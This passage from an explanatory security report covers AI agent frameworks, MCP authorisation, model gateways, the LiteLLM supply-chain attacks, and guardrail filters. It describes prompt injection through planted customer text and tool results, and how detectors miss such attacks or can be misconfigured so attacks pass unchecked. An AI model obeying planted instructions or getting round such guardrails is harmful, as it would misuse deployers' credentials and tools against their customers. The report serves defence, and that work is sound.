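In both cases, the developers relied on the customer or the cloud team for protection, and that protection was inadequate. We can't tell from two unnamed products how common such mistakes are.

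Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. It had many more protections, including lists of approved users and a sandbox for tools. But by default its main session ran outside the sandbox, usually with all the privileges of the computer's owner. A hijacked session could therefore, at least in theory, rewrite OpenClaw's settings and turn off the other protections.

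### MCP's optional login

A framework's defaults affect the applications developers build with it, while a protocol's rules affect every product that connects through it. MCP is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with it, four times as many as at the start of the year. The number of developers is much smaller, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

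Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current version of the rules, makes authorisation optional, so a tool server that accepts requests from anybody still conforms to the protocol. If a server supports authorisation, the rules depend on how the agent's application reaches it. A server on the web "should" follow the protocol's procedure, which in specifications means a strong recommendation. A server that runs as a program on the user's own machine should instead take its credentials from that machine's settings. This exception is sensible because a web login between two programs on the same computer would add little.

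The procedure for web servers builds on OAuth, a widely used way for a person to let one program act for them in another without sharing their password. If the shop's agent calls a refund server without an access token, the server rejects the call and directs the agent's application to an authorisation server, which handles logins. Once the user logs in there and consents, the authorisation server issues a token that the application must attach to every later request.

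The rules also require the application to name the server it wants the token for, and each server must reject tokens meant for another. Suppose the agent also connects to a malicious parcel-tracking server. Without these rules, that server might collect a token from the agent and use it to pay refunds, but under them the refund server would reject a token issued for parcel tracking. A thief who stole the refund token could still use it at the refund server until it expired, which is why Dantuluri and Sundi give MCP only partial credit here.

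Limits on what the agent may do are weaker. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that an application request only the permissions it needs. Dantuluri and Sundi also found no rule that narrows an agent's permissions when it delegates work to another agent. The shop's order-lookup agent could receive a valid token that also lets it pay refunds.

The rules have tightened with each revision, although authorisation has stayed optional. The worked example in the March 2025 version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), had the tool server handle logins and issue tokens itself. The June 2025 version moved both jobs to a dedicated authorisation server and left the tool server to check the tokens, as Parecki (2025) summarised it. That revision also introduced a requirement to name the server for which a token is meant, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol,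 2025). The November 2025 revision let servers request further permissions step by step, according to its own change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The latest revision deals with applications that use several authorisation servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires an application to check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response names one, before exchanging the authorisation code for a token. The application must also keep the credentials from each server separate.

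The project has reversed at least one of its recommendations. In March 2025 it strongly recommended that applications register automatically with servers they had not used before, because manual registration "would create friction for users". In July 2026 it deprecated that method in favour of another. It will keep deprecated features for at least twelve months, but developers who followed the 2025 recommendation now have code to replace.

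Many servers don't follow the procedure at all. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, Zhou and colleagues measured 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet and found that more than 40% offered their tools without any authentication. Some of those may have nothing to protect, for example if they only report the weather. But all 119 OAuth-enabled servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw in their authentication, so making authorisation compulsory wouldn't be enough by itself.

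### Ray and the missing login

The best-documented dispute over a missing login concerns Ray, an open-source framework from Anyscale that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. Ray isn't specifically an agent framework, but its makers faced the same decision about the control panel. Ray's users include OpenAI, Netflix and Uber, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*.

In 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox reported that two of Ray's components required no login. Anyone who could reach them over a network could submit jobs, delete other people's jobs and potentially take over every machine in the cluster. The US government's National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw on November 28 of that year.

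Anyscale replied two days later in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), calling the missing login "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send it, so Anyscale expected them to keep untrusted machines away from the whole cluster. The company had considered a login but feared that customers would rely on it and neglect network security. It nonetheless promised to add one as a second layer of defence. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is still labelled "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's position that Ray belongs only in a strictly controlled network.

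Some users had put Ray on the open internet anyway. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo described ongoing attacks on these exposed clusters. TechTarget reported that the attacks could expose sensitive data and let attackers hijack computing power. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts worldwide that month. That is a small number for such a widely used product, but a single exposed host can give access to a whole cluster.

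Anyscale released the promised login in version 2.52.0 of Ray on November 26, 2025, but left it off by default. The same day, the security company VulnCheck filed a new vulnerability entry about that default, *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

The entry lasted six days. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that VulnCheck withdrew it at the request of MITRE, which helps run the catalogue of vulnerabilities. The reasons were that it conflicted with the 2023 entry and that the default was not a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". The vendor's own account of how customers should use its product thus helped decide whether an unsafe default counted as a flaw. NVD leaves rejected entries out of its search results by default, so a security team that searches there won't find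 the warning.

Anyscale had shifted its position by August 2026, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed another Ray flaw as one that attackers were exploiting. The flaw, already fixed in version 2.52.0, let a malicious web page send commands to a copy of Ray on the visitor's computer. Writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) urged users to turn on the login for development as well as production, and announced that the company was working to make it the default. The flaw weakens the argument that a network boundary is enough, because the developer's browser was already inside the boundary.

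According to Ray's current documentation, version 2.59 turns on login by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. In 2.59, if the user has not created a token, one of the usual commands for starting a cluster prints a warning but still starts it without a login. The token never expires and is shared by everyone who uses the cluster, so it has the drawbacks of the long-lived keys that Datadog found on Azure.

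Customers get the new default only when they upgrade. Saglam lists places where old versions of Ray tend to remain, including project files that specify an exact version and long-running notebooks.

### The makers' case for flexible defaults

Framework makers have a reasonable case for leaving security choices to developers. A framework serves many kinds of application, and its makers can't know who may issue refunds at a particular shop. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks they scored claims to be an authorisation system. A developer trying out an idea on a laptop also has little use for an identity system, and may abandon a tool that requires one.

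Strict settings can also backfire. Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw's permissions applied at several levels, from the whole system down to a single tool, with complicated rules about which level took priority. Users who didn't understand the rules might loosen the permissions or write a policy that didn't mean what they intended. An automated audit would miss that mistake because the policy would look valid. Anyscale has a similar worry about false confidence.

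These arguments are strongest for rules that depend on the business. Only the shop can choose its refund limit, and a default set by the framework would often be wrong. The arguments are weaker for a login or a sandbox, which nearly every deployer needs in some form and which a vendor can supply without knowing the deployer's business. When a program starts a new cluster on a single machine, Ray now creates the token automatically, so the developer has nothing to set up. With many machines, someone must copy the token to each one before upgrading. That extra work may explain why Anyscale started with single machines, but it doesn't explain why Anyscale left the login off by default on them in 2025.

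Experimental evidence suggests that a framework could include more protection and remain useful. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built filters, permission checks and a way to undo changes into the software that runs an agent. Attack success fell by about 42% on average compared with an unprotected version, and the agents remained about as good at their tasks. More than half of the successful attacks would still succeed, so agents would still need narrow credentials.

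Eykholt and colleagues' tests, however, led them to doubt that typical developers can learn enough about prompt injection and sandboxes to protect agents themselves. They ask researchers to provide "plug-and-play" components, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call. Both commercial teams they tested had professional developers and still got the sandbox wrong, which supports this view.

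Vendors have begun to sell this kind of protection as part of larger platforms. Red Hat, for example, adds network controls around Ray by default in version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI workloads. Some gateways also add tool-call checks that the framework lacks. A company that uses such a platform gets protection its developers might never have written. But it also relies on another vendor's defaults, and a mistake in a shared sandbox would affect every customer that uses it.

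## What do model gateways standardise, and what do they put at risk?

A deployer can put one gateway in front of all its agents instead of writing the missing checks into each one. Suppose the online shop now runs three agents: one for refunds, one that writes product descriptions and one that helps its programmers. Without a gateway, each agent needs a copy of a key to the model provider's service. As Baeke (2026) points out in *agentgateway*, the shop also has no single place to see which models its agents use or what the calls cost.

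With a gateway, a request from the refund agent goes through roughly these steps, though the order varies between products:

1. The gateway checks who is calling. The agent presents an internal key, which the shop issued and which works only at the gateway.
2. It looks up what that key allows, such as certain models, a number of tokens per minute or a monthly budget, and refuses requests that go over.
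3. Guardrails inspect the text.
4. The gateway picks a model and, if necessary, translates the request into the format that the model's provider uses.
5. It replaces the internal key with the provider's real one and forwards the request.
6. When the reply comes back, the gateway may filter that too. It logs the token count and the cost, and passes the reply to the agent.

The key swap matters most for security. The agent never holds the provider's key, so an attacker can't use planted text to trick the agent into revealing it. The shop can also cancel one agent's internal key without affecting the other two agents.

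Tool calls can also go through a gateway. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source product of the same name from Tuskira. The product keeps credentials for services such as GitHub in an encrypted store and gives each agent a profile of permitted tools. It shows an agent only the tools in its profile and checks permission again at each call, so a hijacked agent that requests any other tool gets an error. Dantuluri and Sundi found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen lacked this kind of check outside the model.

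Some of these features have become standard. LiteLLM, Tuskira's gateway and agentgateway (an open-source project hosted by the Linux Foundation) all check callers' keys, hold the real credentials and track usage. LiteLLM and agentgateway also offer budgets and guardrails.

### How interchangeable do gateways make models?

Step 4 depends largely on the request format that LiteLLM borrowed from OpenAI. Agentgateway offers something similar. According to *Agentgateway v1.3.0* (Maniak, 2026), developers send every request to one address and name the model in the request. Switching from a GPT model to Claude can then be as simple as changing the name, and the shop's limits and filters stay in place. This makes the shop less locked in to the model provider, though it may come to depend on the gateway instead.

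Gateways can lose information when they translate requests between formats. Agentgateway's *Release notes* for version 1.6 describe a change in how the gateway converts requests written for Anthropic's models into OpenAI's formats. The conversion it now prefers drops the record of the model's earlier reasoning, which the previous conversion kept.

A translation error can also raise costs without causing any visible fault. In July 2026, a LiteLLM update rearranged some requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on their way to Amazon Bedrock. The answers were still correct, but Bedrock reused less of the text it had already processed. LiteLLM reported that daily spending rose two- to threefold for the teams that complained.

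Gateways also standardise practices that differ between providers, such as how to count tokens. Suppose an agent sends a 10,000-token prompt, and the provider has cached 8,000 of those tokens from an earlier request. Anthropic reports 2,000 input tokens, while OpenAI reports 10,000. Agentgateway used to pass on each provider's number, so a limit of 100,000 input tokens a minute would have allowed 50 such prompts a minute to Anthropic but only 10 to OpenAI.

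Since version 1.5, agentgateway has counted cached tokens for every provider, so the limit is now 10 prompts for both. This is more consistent, but a customer who had set the limit based on Anthropic's lower counts would reach it sooner after upgrading.

### Security rules that arrive with an update

A gateway's maker can change its customers' security practice more directly by changing what the product checks. *MCP gateways & scanners* (Agent Security Index, 2026) reports two such changes in agentgateway 1.7.0, released on October 27, 2026.

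Its prompt guards now inspect the output of tools by default. In version 1.5 this was optional, and only guards that search for fixed text patterns supported it. This matters because planted instructions often arrive through a tool. If the refund agent looks up a customer's old emails, a guard that reads only the chat would miss an instruction hidden in one of them. The new default doesn't help customers who have no guard, and a guard may still fail to recognise an instruction it inspects.

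Version 1.7.0 also blocks requests to certain internal addresses when the gateway works out the destination from the request instead of from a fixed list. The blocked addresses include that of AWS's credential service for virtual machines. A company that never switched to the service's safer version therefore gets some protection, though only for traffic that passes through the gateway.

Vendors haven't agreed on what should happen when a guardrail fails. Since version 1.6, agentgateway has rejected content if an external guardrail service fails while checking a streamed reply. Customers who want the old behaviour, which let the content through, must set "failOpen". OpenAI's guardrails library lets content through by default and blocks it only in an optional strict mode.

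A new default in a gateway can reach existing customers as soon as they upgrade, whereas AWS's safer defaults covered only new resources. The release notes for version 1.6 warn customers to review the changes before upgrading because several defaults are different. Upgrades can remove an unsafe default much faster, but they can also break something that worked before.

Portkey, another gateway company, tried to set a convention for reporting guardrail results through status codes, the three-digit numbers that accompany every reply on the web, such as 404 for a missing page. Portkey returns 246 if a guardrail check fails but the request goes through anyway, and 446 if the gateway blocks it.

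The numbers are well chosen because programs that don't recognise a code are supposed to go by its first digit, so they treat 246 as a success and 446 as an error. But neither number has an official meaning, and another gateway could use them for something else. Other vendors don't appear to have adopted the codes as they have OpenAI's request format, so the codes are best described as one company's convention.

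### Three gateways before anyone configures them

The three gateways have treated unknown callers differently. Until a fix in 2026, LiteLLM gave every caller an administrator's powers if the customer hadn't set up authentication. Agentgateway's default authentication for MCP traffic was permissive until version 1.0 made it strict. Tuskira's gateway expects a key with every request, but unless an administrator ties the key to a profile, the caller can choose any profile. Someone who stole such a key could use any tool available to any of the company's agents.

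LiteLLM's old default left some gateways exposed. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz examined 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% (about 295) required no login or accepted the default master key. The share among all LiteLLM gateways may be lower, because those on the public internet are probably less carefully run than those inside a company's network. But Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments, so even a small share would be many companies.

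The products agree more on internal addresses. Tuskira's gateway always blocks the address of the cloud credential service, and it refuses connections to most other private addresses unless the customer makes an exception. Tuskira's file for local testing contains two such exceptions, which customers are supposed to remove before sharing the gateway. One LiteLLM feature forwards requests to any address without checking it, and Shriki notes that LiteLLM doesn't treat this as a vulnerability. That may be reasonable if only trusted administrators can use the feature, but anyone can use it on a gateway without a login.

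By default, Tuskira's demonstration setup saves the full text of prompts and replies, up to a mebibyte each, so that an administrator can read them later. If the shop used this setup, it would have a second copy of customers' messages to protect.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

A company can run LiteLLM as a central gateway, and a developer can install it as a library inside a single program. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package.

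The attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for security flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces it to March 19, when the attackers changed version labels in a Trivy repository to point to malicious code. Because LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy to scan LiteLLM, the attackers were able to get a token for uploading packages to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software.

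They used this token to upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). They didn't need to alter LiteLLM's source code or go through its release process.

LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained malware that searched the machine for secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists environment variables (settings in which programs often keep their keys), login keys for other machines, database passwords, and credentials for AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Kubernetes. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran every time Python started, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM.

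A mistake in the attackers' code exposed the attack. The file they added started a new copy of Python, which ran the file again and started another copy, until the machine ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, who traced the problem to LiteLLM. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, links to the transcripts in which McMahon used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious. Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public discussion of the discovery with spam and used a maintainer's account to close the discussion.

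Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's notice says about 40 minutes, and its chief executive and chief technology officer repeated that figure at a public meeting (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, in *Security Townhall Updates*). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is much more credible because PyPI quarantined the packages. Also, if the packages had been available for only 40 minutes, they would have been gone by 11:20, before McMahon discovered the problem.

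The download counts also differ mostly because they cover windows of different lengths. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, while *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an outside analyst's count of 46,996 over only 46 minutes. Both work out to roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute.

The number of victims is harder to establish, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, gives the highest figures, at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is over three times PyPI's download count, so it probably includes pipelines that were only at risk.

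Whether a customer was hit depended largely on a default in Python's usual installer, which fetches the newest version of a package unless the developer asks for a particular one. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version. Many developers had LiteLLM only because another package installed it. The analyst whom Willison cites found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had no version limit that would have kept out the malicious releases.

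The safest LiteLLM customers in March were those who had taken the vendor's packaged defaults. Customers who ran the official gateway image, a ready-made copy of the whole program, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

LiteLLM deleted the packages, replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate and paused new releases. On March 30 it published a clean version through a rebuilt release system. LiteLLM now ran security scans in an isolated environment and kept release credentials in a separate repository, to make them harder for a malicious scanner to reach. It also replaced its permanent PyPI token with Trusted Publishing, which gives the release system short-lived credentials.

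### The second compromise, in October

Seven months later, attackers got malware into LiteLLM again. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written on behalf of the company, describes how they did it.

On May 27, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to its own installation of an experimental tool for running agents. The team noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool, which held a token with full control of LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub. The tool needed a token to submit code, but it could have had a much weaker one. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.

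LiteLLM normally required each release to be approved from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week, to publish fixes more often, the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.

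The new release system offered little protection because the attacker now controlled it. The system built, signed and published the malicious version on October 21, including the official gateway images, which had been safe in March. A customer who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid. PyPI stopped distributing the package after 1 hour and 43 minutes, but removing the images took 2 hours and 40 minutes because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release weren't affected.

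Both attacks depended on long-lived credentials, and both malicious releases were gone within three hours. PyPI recommends that developers set their installers to ignore any package less than, say, three days old, which would have kept out both releases. This also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them. Companies that use ready-made images need their own waiting period.

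### Is one gateway safer than scattered keys?

A gateway lets a company enforce its rules in one place, but an attacker can also collect the company's keys there. In October, the attacker mainly sought tokens for AI models in LiteLLM's other internal systems. An attacker who hijacks a gateway can also read every prompt and reply, and use any tools the gateway connects to.

Each of the gateway's functions has had security flaws. In LiteLLM, a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys exposed the database behind it, and a feature for writing custom guardrails let anyone with administrator access run code on the machine. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that its logs could include callers' credentials in plain text. Other gateways have had similar problems. The Agentic AI Foundation describes one in agentgateway, where before version 1.4.0 a caller could open a session on a restricted route and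 then use it under another route's looser rules. The makers have fixed all of these flaws, but customers are protected only after they upgrade.

The March attack is weaker evidence against gateways than it may seem. The malware took keys from any machine with the bad package, but the official gateway image was safe. A company that had no gateway but used LiteLLM as a library in each agent could have lost all its keys. The attack was so large because many companies used the same supplier. The October attack is better evidence of the danger of keeping all of a company's keys in one service, because the malware was in the gateway image itself.

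Defenders of gateways reply that the alternative is also unsafe. Pogorelec writes that a team without a gateway typically copies model keys and tool credentials into the settings file of every agent, on every laptop and build machine. Anyone who gets one of these files gets the keys in it. The company may not know how many copies exist, which makes it hard to cancel a key without breaking something.

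A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a company has 20 agents on separate machines, each with a 2% chance of leaking its keys in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

If all the agents hold copies of the same key, there is a 33% chance that the key will leak. A gateway that holds the only copy is safer if its own chance of a leak is below 33%.

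If each of the 20 agents has its own key, and each key has a 2% chance of being lost in a year, the company can expect to lose 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 keys a year. A gateway that holds all 20 keys and has the same 2% risk also loses 0.4 keys a year on average, but it loses all 20 at once, about one year in 50. If the gateway is a more attractive target and its risk is 10%, the average rises to 2 keys a year, five times as many as without the gateway.

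A gateway is therefore probably an improvement for a company that would otherwise copy one powerful key everywhere. The case for one is weaker if the company can give each agent its own short-lived credential with narrow permissions, because a thief would gain little from stealing one. The shop could combine the two approaches by keeping refund credentials out of the gateway that serves its other agents.

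Comparing similar companies with and without gateways would give better evidence. The comparison would measure how often each group loses keys, how many it loses at a time, how long the stolen keys keep working and how much the thefts cost. Wiz might be able to start on this, since it can see which of its customers run LiteLLM. Companies with gateways probably use more AI and have more keys to steal, so Wiz would have to adjust for that.

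## How much protection does a guardrail product give?

A gateway can pass every prompt, reply and tool result through a guardrail, but this helps only if the guardrail can distinguish attacks from ordinary text. The online shop needs a guardrail that stops planted instructions without blocking customers who have genuine complaints about broken kettles.

### Four ways to check a message

Guardrail products use four main methods, often together. Suppose again that a customer pastes in a paragraph claiming the store manager has lifted all refund limits.

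Pattern matching searches for particular words or formats. It is fast and works well for data like card numbers, which always look much the same. But it would catch the false claim about the manager only if somebody had listed that wording in advance.

A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from examples of safe and unsafe text. It scores each new message, and it can recognise wording that was not in its examples if the message resembles them.

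A deployer can also ask a general-purpose model to act as a judge. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave two such models a user's request and the result of a tool call, and asked whether the result was meant to make the agent do something the user hadn't requested. A judge can take the agent's task into account, but it needs more computing power than a classifier. Liu's judges had 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while all but one of the classifiers in the study had fewer than 600 million.

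Fixed rules on tool calls apply without trying to recognise an attack. UiPath's *Custom guardrails* describes rules that developers attach to a single tool to check its inputs and outputs, and which can bring in a human under certain conditions. A $200 limit on refunds is such a rule, and it holds whatever the customer wrote about the manager.

Classifiers and judges produce scores, so somebody has to choose a threshold above which the product acts. Suppose the planted paragraph scores 0.8 and an honest but furious complaint scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, 0.7 blocks only the attack, and 0.9 lets both through. In practice, some honest messages score higher than some attacks, so every threshold blocks some honest messages, lets some attacks through, or does both.

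Products differ widely in how they balance missing harmful content against wrongly flagging safe content. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content filters, Google's ShieldGemma 9B wrongly flagged 3.8% of safe items but missed 50.2% of harmful ones. Another filter, Aegis 7B, missed 16.7% of harmful items but wrongly flagged 18.7% of safe ones. Some of ShieldGemma's misses may come from its threshold. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that it balanced the two kinds of error best at a threshold of about 0.1, well below the customary 0.5.

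### What Azure and Amazon turn on

The large cloud services offer a few named levels, so most customers will never choose a number like 0.1. The table compares text filtering in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails.

| | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm; on at "medium" for prompts and replies | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct; the customer creates a guardrail and chooses the levels |
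| Attacks in the user's prompt | On | The customer must configure the filter |
| Attacks hidden in tool results | Not among the defaults; checks on tool results are in preview, for agents only | AWS's guide to the prompt-attack filter covers only user prompts |
| What "high" does | Blocks only the most severe content | Blocks everything flagged with at least low confidence |

Azure's default filters protect customers who don't change any settings. Microsoft applies them to nearly all its Azure OpenAI models, along with checks for copyrighted text and code in replies. Customers can adjust the filter levels, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn off the harmful-content filters completely.

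The "high" setting has opposite effects on the two services, so a company that uses both could easily misconfigure one. Even Microsoft's overview of its guardrails calls "low" the least restrictive setting, although "low" blocks the most.

The levels also measure different things. Azure's levels rate how severe the content is, whereas Bedrock's rate confidence that it is harmful, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid" as an example of low-severity hate, so it should pass Azure's default filter. Bedrock might well classify the same sentence as an insult with high confidence, and would then block it even at its weakest active setting. An angry customer's message could therefore reach the shop's refund agent on Azure but be blocked on Bedrock.

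Turning on Bedrock's prompt-attack filter doesn't always block attacks. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that, with two of the methods for calling a model, developers must put tags around the user's text, or Bedrock won't check it for prompt attacks. Customers can also set the filter to detect attacks without blocking them.

Neither service's defaults do much to stop instructions hidden in tool results. Azure customers must add checks for them to an agent's guardrail, and these checks work only for agents built in Microsoft's own agent service. Ordinary agents inherit their model's guardrail, but a hosted agent, which the customer supplies as a packaged program, runs without one unless the customer includes an optional setting, according to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*. The hosted agent's model may still have its own filter.

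Other vendors add their own defaults on top of Azure's. Maxim AI's gateway, Bifrost, which offers guardrails only in its paid edition, can send text to Azure for checking. According to Maxim AI's *Configuring Azure AI Content Safety in Bifrost*, the check for harmful content is on by default and both checks for prompt injection are off. The company describes all three as defaulting to "their safe states".

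### How a vendor's categories spread

A shop that sets up a guardrail on Azure starts from Microsoft's list of risks. In the set-up wizard, the customer picks a risk from a menu, and Microsoft recommends where to check for it and how to respond. In a newer guided version, the customer describes the agent's purpose, and the tool translates the answers into risk categories. Microsoft sensibly advises customers to tailor guardrails to each agent instead of applying one default, but the tailoring still uses Microsoft's categories. The shop's main worry is probably false refund claims, which none of the four harm categories covers.

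The categories then reach customers through other companies' products. MuleSoft's gateway includes an *Azure Content Safety Policy* that uses Azure's four categories and its severity scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6. Turbot's *Hate Filter Output Strength* for Bedrock defaults to medium, which Turbot calls the "AWS-recommended baseline".

Security scanners can make the same settings close to compulsory. Trend Micro's rule *Configure Content Filter Strength for Bedrock Guardrails* requires all five of Amazon's harmful-content categories to be set to medium or above, for both prompts and replies, and labels a failure "High (not acceptable risk)". Suppose the shop also sells kitchen knives and sets the violence filter to low because customers' questions about blades keep triggering it. The shop would fail the check even if it had tested the change carefully and a stricter filter would have stopped no attacks.

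Scanners are even stricter about prompt attacks. Datadog's *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Prompt Attack filter enabled*, a rule in the company's security product, requires the filter to block attacks at high sensitivity. Prowler's *Configure Prompt Attack Filter with the highest strength for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also requires "high". These rules help find filters that somebody forgot to turn on. But checking only the filter's settings can't show whether developers tagged the user's text or how many attacks the filter catches.

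People also disagree about what is unsafe, so no list of categories can be neutral. Tasawong and colleagues took a set of culturally sensitive texts from Southeast Asia and had four people label each one. The labelers disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. The researchers added a "sensitive" label for such cases, but the filters they examined in detail tended to classify these texts confidently as either safe or harmful.

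In November NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until December 18. It sorts attacks by features such as when in a system's life they happen and what the attacker wants and knows. NIST wants it to give later standards a common vocabulary. Customers could eventually use it as a starting list of threats instead of relying on a vendor's, though a shop would still have to decide which insults to tolerate.

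### When attacks are rare

Scanners push customers towards sensitive filters, but false alarms push them the other way. Suppose the filter sees a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. It detects 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the honest requests. The day's alerts are then

0.95 × 100 = 95 real attacks, and

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.9%, are real attacks. At one minute per alert, the shop would need about 21 people working eight-hour days to find those 95. If the filter blocked requests automatically, it would reject nearly 10,000 legitimate ones every day.

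A filter can do very well in a test and still raise mostly false alarms in use, because real attacks are rare. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses a set of real chatbot prompts, roughly 7% of them toxic. At that rate, about 88% of the same filter's alerts would be correct. In the example, attacks are 700 times rarer, at 0.01% of requests, and only about 1% of alerts would be correct.

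Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few attacks. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alarms a day, and 8.7% of alerts would be real. Raising detection from 95% to 100% instead would add only five real alerts, and still only about 1% of alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 honest requests.

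Reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks. If a less sensitive filter cut false alarms to 0.1% and detection to 70%, 30 attacks a day would get through instead of 5. Many shops would probably accept that, because they hear from blocked customers immediately and may never find out about the extra attacks.

Microsoft's support forum has examples of this pressure. Varshney (2025), a moderator there, told a customer that the default filters can block legitimate inputs and suggested creating a custom filter with different severity levels. Din (2026), another user, advised someone with a similar problem to disable the checks for prompt attacks, calling them "notorious for over-triggering". Two forum answers can't show how common such changes are.

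Customers can also set the filter to record suspicious messages without blocking them. Bedrock offers this option for prompt attacks, and Azure offers it for models but not for agents. Only recording messages avoids blocking legitimate users by mistake and leaves evidence for an investigation, but it doesn't stop the attack.

False alarms add up for agents because one task may involve several tool results. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of results and each task needs five, the filter interrupts about 5% of tasks, assuming the errors are independent.

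### Tests on tool results

Liu measured how often fifteen prompt-injection detectors raise false alarms. Anyone can download these detectors, though some require accepting a licence. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, includes the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran these calls without any model or attack, so every flag on the 339 results was a false alarm. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

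Liu then planted known attacks in the data the tools returned, and also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and code. To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless text in that benchmark. The table's two false-alarm columns use the detectors' default thresholds, and its three detection columns use the adjusted ones.

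| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks interrupted | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 2% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 7% | 18% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 30% | 60% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30% | 69% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% |

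PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password update. An agent using it at the default threshold would fail more than half of AgentDojo's tasks even when no attacker is present.

PIGuard was also the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo, probably because its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu left out the attacks PIGuard had trained on, but the remaining ones came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai had concluded from BIPIA in 2025 that PIGuard was effective against planted instructions. A customer who relied on that conclusion could have bought almost no protection for an agent like the one in AgentDojo.

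Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the tests. Its makers had trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, so its training text was similar in form to the benchmarks. That form seems to matter more than the specific attacks in the training data. PIGuard's training data included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52% of those attacks, compared with 56% of the ones that were not in its training data.

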